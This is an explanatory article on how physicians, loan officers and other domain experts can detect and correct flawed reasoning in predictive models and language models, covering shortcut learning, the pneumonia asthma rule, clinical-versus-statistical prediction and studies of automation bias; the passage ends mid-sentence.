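# How domain experts correct the reasoning of AI models in medicine and finance

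## What does it mean to correct a model's reasoning?

A predictive model in medicine or finance is a computer program that turns facts about a patient or borrower into a score, such as the probability that the patient will die in hospital or that the borrower will stop repaying. Physicians, loan officers and fraud analysts read these scores before they decide, and sometimes one of them can see that a score rests on a bad reason. These people are domain experts, trained in the field where the decision is made but usually not in machine learning. An expert who replaces the model's answer in one case overrides the model but does not change it. Correcting the model's reasoning means changing what it relies on, or how it uses that information, so that its later answers change too.

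### How a model learns a score

A lender builds a credit model from its past loans. For each loan it has features, which are the facts known when the borrower applied (income, existing debt, time in the current job), and a label, which records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. In the simplest kind of model, every feature has a weight, the number of points it adds to the score or takes off. Training starts with arbitrary weights, scores the past loans, uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that gap until it stops shrinking. If borrowers who had been in their jobs only a short time defaulted more often in the records, training gives a short time in the job a negative weight, without anyone specifying that it is a bad sign.

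Neural networks, the kind of model that reads X-rays, learn in much the same way but with millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Large language models are neural networks that learn from text and write their answers in words.

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one prediction. If a model only adds up points, those points are the attributions. For a neural network, separate software has to estimate them. One such tool, LIME, feeds the network many randomly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the outputs. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* that this sampling can give an imprecise picture of how the model decided. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, by Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), a data scientist in banking reports that LIME gave him very different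 results from run to run. Even a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what actually determined the output, may be too coarse to act on. Teso and colleagues point out that when an attribution highlights a red sports car in a photograph, the viewer cannot tell whether the prediction depended on the car, on its being a sports car, or on the colour.

### Accurate for a bad reason

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label in the records, regardless of why it does. Researchers at Dartmouth Health demonstrated this by training models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. The models were 73% accurate for beer and 63% for beans, according to ZME Science. Neither figure is high, but a knee should carry no information about beans, so the models must have used something else that happened to correlate with diet in that collection of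 images. Brandon Hill, a co-author, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume such a model sees what a human with better eyesight would see.

Medical models also rely on shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traced most of the performance of one family of chest X-ray models to them. The developers had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections, so any feature that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists another case, in which models used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so such a model would be least useful for patients who haven't been treated yet.

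Treatment is a common confounder, a factor that makes a feature look protective or harmful when it is not. For example, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals gave those with asthma more intensive care. Testing on more past cases may not expose the fault if those cases share it. In the COVID-19 study, some shortcuts also held up on images from outside hospitals. A radiologist who knows what a drain is for can object to a model's reliance on it without needing a test set.

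### Four things an expert can change

If the expert does object, what happens next depends on what he or she can change. For example, a hypothetical lender's model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 2 for each $10,000 of yearly income, subtracts 1 for each $1,000 of existing debt, and subtracts 15 for anyone less than a year in the current job. It approves anyone who scores at least 55. A junior doctor applies with an income of $60,000, debts of $4,000 and five months in her post. She scores 50 + 12 − 4 − 15 = 43, and the model declines her. The loan officer sees from the attributions that the job deduction caused the rejection. He also knows that the hospitals in his town move their trainees to a new post every year, so a short time in a job is little evidence of whether a trainee will repay.

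He can override the answer and approve her by hand, but her score stays at 43. When she applies again a year later, from her next post and with $5,000 of debt, the model scores her at 42 and declines her again.

He can instead correct the reason in her case by removing the job deduction and letting the model score her on the rest. She now scores 58, and 57 the year after. This is a local correction, meaning it applies to a single case or patient. It is more disciplined than the override because income and debt still count. If she had owed $10,000, her corrected score would have been 52 and she would still have been refused.

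A rule that applies to all cases goes further. If the officer can add "no job deduction for trainee doctors" to the model, the score of a second trainee, whom he has never met, rises from 42 to 57. A third trainee with heavy debts rises from 33 to 48 and is still declined, but now because of the debts, a reason the officer would accept. The rule's wording matters, because if he had dropped the deduction for everybody, a salesman five months into his latest job would have gone from 44 to 59 and got his loan.

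Finally, the lender can retrain the model after splitting the feature in two (a short time in a training post, a short time in any other job) and adding the repayment records of former trainees. Training sets all the weights together, so any of them may change. Suppose the model now deducts 1 point for a short time in a training post, 18 for a short time in any other job, and 1.2 for every $1,000 of debt. The trainees do about as well as under the rule, but a clerk with eight years in her job drops from 55 to 54.4 and loses an approval that nobody had questioned.

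| Application | Original model | Override | Reason corrected in one file | Rule for trainees | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor: income $60,000, debt $4,000 | 43, declined | 43, approved by hand | 58, approved | 58, approved | 56.2, approved |
| Same doctor a year later: debt $5,000 | 42, declined | 42, declined | 57, approved | 57, approved | 55, approved |
| Second trainee: income $50,000, debt $3,000 | 42, declined | 42, declined | 42, declined | 57, approved | 55.4, approved |
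| Third trainee: income $50,000, debt $12,000 | 33, declined | 33, declined | 33, declined | 48, declined | 44.6, declined |
| Salesman, five months in job: income $70,000, debt $5,000 | 44, declined | 44, declined | 44, declined | 44, declined | 40, declined |
| Clerk, eight years in job: income $40,000, debt $3,000 | 55, approved | 55, approved | 55, approved | 55, approved | 54.4, declined |

The rule and the retraining are both global corrections, since they apply to every case. The rule's effects are easier to foresee. The officer can work out on paper whom it will affect, but he can't know the clerk's result after retraining until somebody runs the new model.

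The same choices exist for language models. *In-Place Feedback (2025)* describes a method in which an expert edits the model's earlier response directly. The model then continues from the edited text, which corrects its reasoning in that conversation. *CARF (2026)* describes a change to training for a model that screens scientific articles. When the model's decision differs from the expert's, the expert reads the model's written reasoning and notes what is wrong with it. These notes become training examples for a smaller model.

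A system for answering clinicians' questions from tables of trial results falls between these. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models (2026)* reports that corrections to 299 questions yielded 24 small programs for deriving values, which the system then applied to 1,201 questions it had not used for feedback. Its F1 score on derived values (a measure that penalises both wrong and missing values) rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. However, the researchers simulated the corrections from reference answers, so the gain reflects error-free feedback, and working clinicians' corrections might well contain errors.

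### From an expert's remark to a changed model

Few loan officers can retrain anything themselves. They tell a data scientist what is wrong, and the data scientist has to turn the remark into something a computer can use. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, sort these translations along two lines. One is the kind of feedback. Domain feedback is a general statement, as when a radiologist names the region that matters in every X-ray of a certain type. Observation feedback concerns particular cases, as when she draws a box around the fracture in each image. The other line is the part of the training that the data scientist alters, and a formula adapted from the preprint of the review, by Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), shows what the parts are:

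$$\theta_{\text{trained}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \sum_{i \in D} L(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here D is the dataset of past cases, and case i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ. The loss L measures how badly a model with weights θ fits a case, and Θ is the set of permitted weights. Training picks the weights in Θ with the smallest total loss. An update can therefore change the data, the loss (the training objective), or the set of permitted weights.

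In the paper's example, a public official asks that a project proposal should never become less likely to win funding because it serves a larger population. The data scientist can add or remove past cases until the data fit this condition. She can also add a penalty to the loss L and minimize L + λR, where R grows whenever the model violates the condition and λ sets how much weight violations get relative to accuracy. With a small λ, the model can still violate the condition in some cases. To rule out exceptions, she can restrict Θ, the set of models she searches, to those that always satisfy the condition.

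Two kinds of feedback and three kinds of update make six combinations:

| | Change the data | Change the training objective | Change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain feedback** | Turn a general rule into labels for cases that have none | Penalise any breach of a stated condition | Edit the weights or curves directly, or choose among several good models |
| **Observation feedback** | Have experts label selected cases, or record what they decide in practice | Penalise reliance on inputs that an expert marked as irrelevant in each case | Add a missing feature or remove a misleading one |

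The kind of feedback an expert gives does not determine how many decisions it affects. A correction to a single loan can shift the score of every later applicant once it enters the dataset. A loan officer's override does not enter the dataset unless someone stores it as a new label. Even then, the label records the officer's decision but not the reason for it, so the model can only infer the reason when it is next trained.

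The taxonomy describes what data scientists could do more than what they already do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods they cite never involved a domain expert, and that nobody has a general way to choose between updates that serve the same purpose or to merge feedback from experts who disagree. They also caution that feedback may add little if the expert cares only about accuracy on cases like those in the training data, because training has already found the best fit to them. The case for correction is then strongest when the existing data is misleading, or when the expert wants something that accuracy does not measure, such as fairness. A correction can be right even if it lowers accuracy on that data.

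### Why reading an explanation is not enough

Most software that explains a model's reasoning doesn't let experts correct it. The loan officer can see the 15-point deduction and know that it is wrong, but his screen only lets him accept or override the answer. If he accepts it, he passes on a decision he believes is mistaken. If he overrides it, the model will still make the same mistake with the next trainee, for him and for colleagues who may not recognise it. Teso and colleagues describe people in this position as "passive observers". Dashboards that monitor models in use also seldom let experts fix the problems they see, according to Chen and colleagues.

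Making a model fully transparent is not enough to let experts correct its reasoning. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)* grants that an interpretable model helps people understand the machine's decision, but notes that it considers no option beyond the one it recommends and gives no help with trade-offs. Explanations can still be useful. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that customer representatives look for explanations that show how to turn a declined loan into an accepted one. In that situation, the representative can change the application, but the model stays the same.

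EluciDebug, a small experimental system for sorting email, let users correct the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Ordinary feedback would let a user mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal. EluciDebug also showed the words behind each decision and let the user raise or lower their weights. Teso and colleagues report that it helped people understand the system better and adapt it faster. Mistakes in sorting email usually do little harm, and the model was simple enough for a layperson to understand its weights, so correcting a model in a hospital or a bank requires more.

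### Five conditions for a useful correction

**Knowledge.** The expert must know something that the model does not, as the loan officer knew about hospital rotations. Expertise does not guarantee this. A consultant told Hong and colleagues about the "superstition" of clients, meaning their firm beliefs about their own data, most of which were true but some of which were folk wisdom.

The expert must also spot the error, which is easy when the model prints a deduction of 15 points and much harder when it highlights part of an image. *Mask of Truth* found, in tests on photographs of the eye, that a model for detecting glaucoma could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature, so a physician who looked at the highlighted region would see nothing wrong.

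The officer needs a way to change the model based on what he noticed, and the method he uses determines which applicants the change affects. Teso and colleagues relay two design principles: users should be able to undo a change easily, and the system should always honour their feedback, because people may stop giving feedback if they find it is ignored.

Somebody must check how the change affected the salesman and the clerk as well as the trainees. When a correction clashes with the data, it may not be obvious which is wrong. One machine-learning lead whom Hong and colleagues interviewed said that if a constraint she believed in badly hurt accuracy, she would have to investigate, and that she lacked good tools for doing so.

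**Authority.** A loan officer may have the authority to approve a loan but not to change the scoring model. For conventional models in banks, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge" by people with expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Independence matters because a person with authority may have the wrong motive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists "fitting intentions" as a requirement for an overseer, along with knowledge of the situation, power over the outcome, and self-control. The bank representatives in the interviews had a strong interest in granting more loans, which could lead a representative to use the trainee rule to approve applicants who will not repay.

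## When does an expert know something the model does not?

An expert's objection to a model is worth acting on only if it rests on knowledge the model lacks. The physicians on a pneumonia project in the 1990s had such knowledge, which helped keep a dangerous model away from patients. But in most studies comparing experts with formulas, the formula predicts at least as well as an expert who sees the same facts, so an expert's confidence that a model is wrong is not enough reason to change it.

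### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for identifying pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, where care costs less and most people are more comfortable. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts picked 46 facts about each patient that might bear on survival, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, and the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

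One of the methods produces a list of if-then rules that anyone can read. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one of the project's datasets, it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana, who worked on both studies, recalls in an AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team showed the rule to its doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted asthmatics at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. This care brought their death rate below that of other patients.

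People without medical training can see that the rule is odd, but an odd rule can also be a discovery. The doctors could explain why this one was not. Asthmatics usually did well because of the care they received in the hospital, and sending them home because they usually do well would take that care away.

The team could see the problem only because the rules were readable. Its neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. On one dataset the gap was wide, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) If the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. The team could have patched that fault, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but it couldn't tell what other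 faults the network had. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home. The team went ahead with logistic regression, in which it could change the asthma weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients, and it again scored asthma as protective. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected the same cause for these two effects but wanted further investigation before anyone removed them. That caution seems right, because an explanation that fits asthma well may not hold for chest pain.

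### Why more records would not remove the error

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get prompt intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. (Both numbers are invented.) A hospital with records of 100 such patients, all of whom got intensive care, would put their death rate at about 5%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 10,000 patients the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points. The estimate is now very precise, but it is still an estimate of the wrong quantity:

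$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \neq P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

The decision to send a patient home depends on how they would do there, which these hospital records don't show. New cases from the same hospitals would have the same gap. Cooper and colleagues checked how their neural network improved with more data and found that its error hardly fell beyond about 3,000 training cases. By then it had learned nearly everything it could about hospital patients from these 46 facts.

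Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that, because their data covered only inpatients, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would test the assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical because it would leave some severely ill people at home. They planned instead to use a database that included outpatients. This would help, but physicians choose whom to send home, so the asthmatics in the outpatient group would probably be the mildest cases.

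Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under the care they normally get, and the model predicts that correctly.

### Formulas against experts

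In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued against the view, which the asthma case might suggest, that physicians should overrule a model whenever they see a reason to. He compared predictions made by a person weighing the facts in their head (clinical) with predictions made by a formula (statistical). *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, reports that he concluded early on that the available comparisons strongly favoured the formula.

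Later comparisons mostly supported him. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, and experts seldom did better.

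These results assume that the expert and the formula work from the same evidence, as Bishop and Trout point out in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. The expert can then do better than the formula only by combining the facts better, and people are worse at combining facts than at gathering them. For *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would test the parts of a faulty engine, how likely each part was to have failed, and how long each test would take. A formula then ordered the tests by time divided by probability. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's order would take an expected 50 minutes and the formula's order 32, although the formula used only his estimates.

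The average time saving was 14%, but the researchers calculated it from the mechanics' estimates and did not measure it on real engines. They also concede that the mechanics may have had aims other than speed. The mechanic with the badly idling engine accepted the formula's order once he had heard the explanation. Another rejected it because his own order followed a causal path through the engine, and a causal story can make a worse method seem better.

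Meehl allowed for an exception, now known as the broken leg. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. Nobody should follow the formula in this case. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, and the friend can see what the injury implies without carefully weighing other facts.

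An expert who may override a formula at will tends to see too many exceptions. Suppose a formula correctly predicts whether a borrower will default in 80 cases out of 100, and a loan officer reverses 20 of its predictions. If his doubts are unrelated to the formula's mistakes, he corrects four errors and spoils 16 correct predictions, and the total falls to 68. If he has real insight, and the formula is wrong in 40% of the cases he reverses, twice its usual rate, he corrects eight and spoils 12. The total is then 76, still worse than if he had left the formula alone. To break even, he needs at least half of the predictions he reverses to be wrong. This gets harder as the formula improves. If it is right 95% of the time, he has to find cases in which it fails ten times as often as usual.

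### A test for information the model lacks

The loan officer with real insight knows something that the formula does not, but he uses it badly. Anyone who compared only his accuracy with the formula's would conclude that he has nothing to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate the difference with two equations, one for the outcome and one for the expert's prediction of it:

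$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1 \qquad\qquad \hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

Both the expert and the algorithm have access to X, but only the expert has access to U. The algorithm's best prediction is X. The expert considers only whether X and U are above or below zero. The term ε₁ represents chance, and ε₂ represents the expert's inconsistency. As an example of inconsistency, Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. The expert's predictions can be far less accurate than the algorithm's and still contain information about U that no algorithm limited to X could provide.

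In practice nobody has a record of U, so the test looks for its effects. Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome. This meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The test has four steps:

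1. Pair up patients whose nine facts are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the physicians' errors, meaning the patients they admitted who had no adverse outcome and the patients they discharged who did.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times (here 1,000) and work out how often the shuffled decisions did better than the real ones.

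The result of the last step is

$$\tau_K = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[F(D_k) \lesssim F(D_0)\right]$$

where D₀ is the real data, D₁ to D_K are the shuffled versions and F is the error. Each term is 1 if a shuffled version has a lower error than the real data and 0 if it has a higher one, and a coin toss settles ties. If physicians know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, it is pure chance which of two identical patients they admit, and the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. A τ close to zero means that the swaps nearly always raise the error, so the physicians must have been telling the patients apart by something else.

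A pair is informative only if the two patients differed in both the physicians' decision and the outcome, because otherwise swapping the decisions doesn't change the number of errors. Among 1,000 pairs with identical facts, 44 differed in both. In 42 of these, the physicians had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome and discharged the other. In the remaining two, they had done the reverse. Chance would split such pairs about evenly (p < 0.001).

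This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something the score did not, but it gives little idea of how much, since only about 4% of the pairs were informative. The result also holds only relative to those nine facts, and a model with more inputs might already include whatever the physicians had noticed. But with hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients would match, and Alur and colleagues say that their method does not scale well to such models. The method also does not account for decisions that change the outcome, as when admission itself saves a life. In these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on urgent procedures, not the emergency physician, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

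Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) build on the same idea in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, improving predictions by using human judgment to separate cases that look the same to the algorithm. They prove that their method improves on any feasible algorithm of the kind they consider. They also find that human judgment helps in particular cases, identifiable in advance, even where the algorithm is better on average. The loan officer would then use his judgment in the kinds of case where it has proved informative and follow the formula elsewhere.

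### Knowledge that justifies a correction

Experts perhaps have the clearest advantage in cases of confounding by treatment, such as the asthma case, because they know what people did between the time a fact was recorded and the outcome. Lenders can have the same problem. If a bank calls every borrower in a risky trade each month to keep payments on track, that trade will look safe in the bank's records, and a model trained on them might recommend dropping the calls. The pattern affects everyone in the group, so the correction should be global.

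An expert may also know a fact that is missing from the record, even when the model interprets the recorded data correctly. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves them out, and Alur and colleagues point out that a patient's electronic record may omit them too. A physician can ask the patient. If the missing fact is rare, correcting the single case makes sense. Blood thinners are common, so a hospital whose physicians repeatedly ask about them would do better to record the answer and add it to the model.

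An expert may also know that the world has changed since the records were made. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found a small jump in risk at age 67. They suggest that retirement may have changed how active people were, what health insurance they had and how readily they sought care. If so, the jump reflects American working life and insurance in the late 1980s, and a reform of either could make the model's estimate wrong. A loan officer who hears that the largest employer in town is about to close also knows something that the model could not have learned from past loans. His advantage lasts only until the lender retrains the model on records that include the resulting defaults. Someone should then remove his correction, because otherwise the model may count the closure twice.

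An expert can also object to a model without disputing any of its predictions, because he or she disagrees about which error is worse. The emergency-department figures from Alur and colleagues show how much can depend on this:

| Who goes into hospital | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
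| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients with a score above 7 is easily the best policy by the usual measure of accuracy. But it would have sent home roughly 410 of the 1,520 or so patients, out of 3,617, who had an adverse outcome, whereas the physicians sent home about 15. It would also have avoided some 1,260 of the physicians' needless admissions, or about three for each additional patient it missed. The policy is therefore better only if missing such a patient is less than about three times as bad as admitting someone needlessly, and few physicians would agree that it is.

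In pneumonia research, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* that the most accurate model will not necessarily have the sensitivity a hospital needs. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues therefore varied the relative penalty for wrongly predicting survival versus wrongly predicting death from 1 to 80 when they built the rule-based models. As the penalty for wrongly predicting survival rose, the models predicted survival for fewer patients and were wrong about fewer of them. A later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), widened the target from death to "dire outcomes", a category that someone had to define.

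How sure an expert has to be also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The loan officer needed to be right in at least half of his reversals because the example treated both errors as equally bad. If sending home a patient with a dangerous bleed is nine times as bad as admitting one without, a physician should admit anyone whose risk is above 10%, even though most of those patients would have been fine at home. Physicians may well disagree about that ratio. A hospital that chooses one ratio and builds it into the model's threshold at least applies the same standard to every patient, which it can't do if physicians each choose their own.

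## Do clinicians notice when a model is wrong?

A physician who knows something the model does not can use that knowledge only after noticing that the model is wrong. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, lists 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of physicians and trainees agreed that a physician who disagrees with an AI recommendation would follow their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. But clinicians often followed wrong advice in experiments.

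### Accuracy falls when the advice is wrong

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Half the physicians saw the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which version each participant had seen, graded the answers against an expert-checked rubric that covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

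*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with flawed suggestions was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

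Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it, may not explain the whole gap. The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the harm done by bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. A physician who spotted all three planted errors would still have had to solve those cases alone, while a colleague in the other group had good advice on all six cases.

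Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, by also measuring how well clinicians did without AI. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one, according to Physician's Weekly.

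Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with the unaided cases, while standard predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model would lower accuracy overall if more than about 28% of its predictions were biased. A hospital could not apply that threshold directly, because it depends on how bad the biased predictions are, but it shows that a model can be right in most cases and still make its users less accurate.

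### Errors that show only across many patients

A physician may miss one wrong diagnosis because the case is hard. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that a model was wrong throughout if they could see every patient's outcome.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

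Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | First experiment: "high" | First experiment: "low" | Second experiment: "high" | Second experiment: "low" |
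|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Patients who would recover at that treatment rate | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The second row, which follows from the treatment rates, suggests how the first group of physicians could have gone wrong. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered, and the label looked right. Asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients for much the same reason, but in this study the physicians created the confounding themselves. They could have detected it by comparing only treated patients, who recovered equally often whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive.

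That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where the same share recovered under either label. The physicians saw many patients take the drug and get better, and they credited the drug. On average, they also left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that patients did just as well without the drug.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they had found the AI and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer had a significant effect on which patients the physicians treated, so scepticism about AI may not protect them much from its mistakes.

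The physicians' behaviour is partly defensible, because they knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an established classification is usually sensible in that position. But this justifies the physicians' treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession, and the task was much simpler than clinical work. Physicians would have more information about real patients, but they often learn the outcomes months later or never.

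### Explanations that fail to expose the error

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians can catch a model's bad recommendation from the reasons it gives. The study included 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, who read short descriptions of patients with depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Five experienced specialists had already rated 24 drugs for every patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0), and the clinician's score was the rating of the chosen drug.

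Each clinician chose a drug 17 times: five times alone, eight times with a correct recommendation and four times with a wrong one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of heart disease from high blood pressure, for whom published guidelines favour other drugs. Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 alone, 0.299 with wrong recommendations and 0.384 with correct ones. The difference between working alone and having correct recommendations was not statistically significant.

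Some of the wrong recommendations came with an explanation:

| What accompanied the wrong recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.298 |
| A placebo: a statement that recommendations rest on the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that supposedly led to the recommendation | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb, such as a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia | 0.327 |

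Clinicians who saw the four facts scored significantly worse than they did alone. However, the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that listing facts is worse than giving no explanation. It also gives hospitals no reason to expect that such a list will protect patients from a wrong recommendation.

The clinicians showed some awareness of the errors. They rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), but were about as confident in the drugs they chose either way. Rejecting more advice did not improve their judgment. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but scores fell as familiarity rose.

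In the *JAMA* trial, explanations did not make up for the harm that the biased predictions caused. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

An explanation may add little even when the model is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so part of the first increase may have come from practice.

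Language models can produce written explanations, which physicians might find easier to check than a map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation (a chain of thought).

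The radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's first-choice diagnosis make that less certain:

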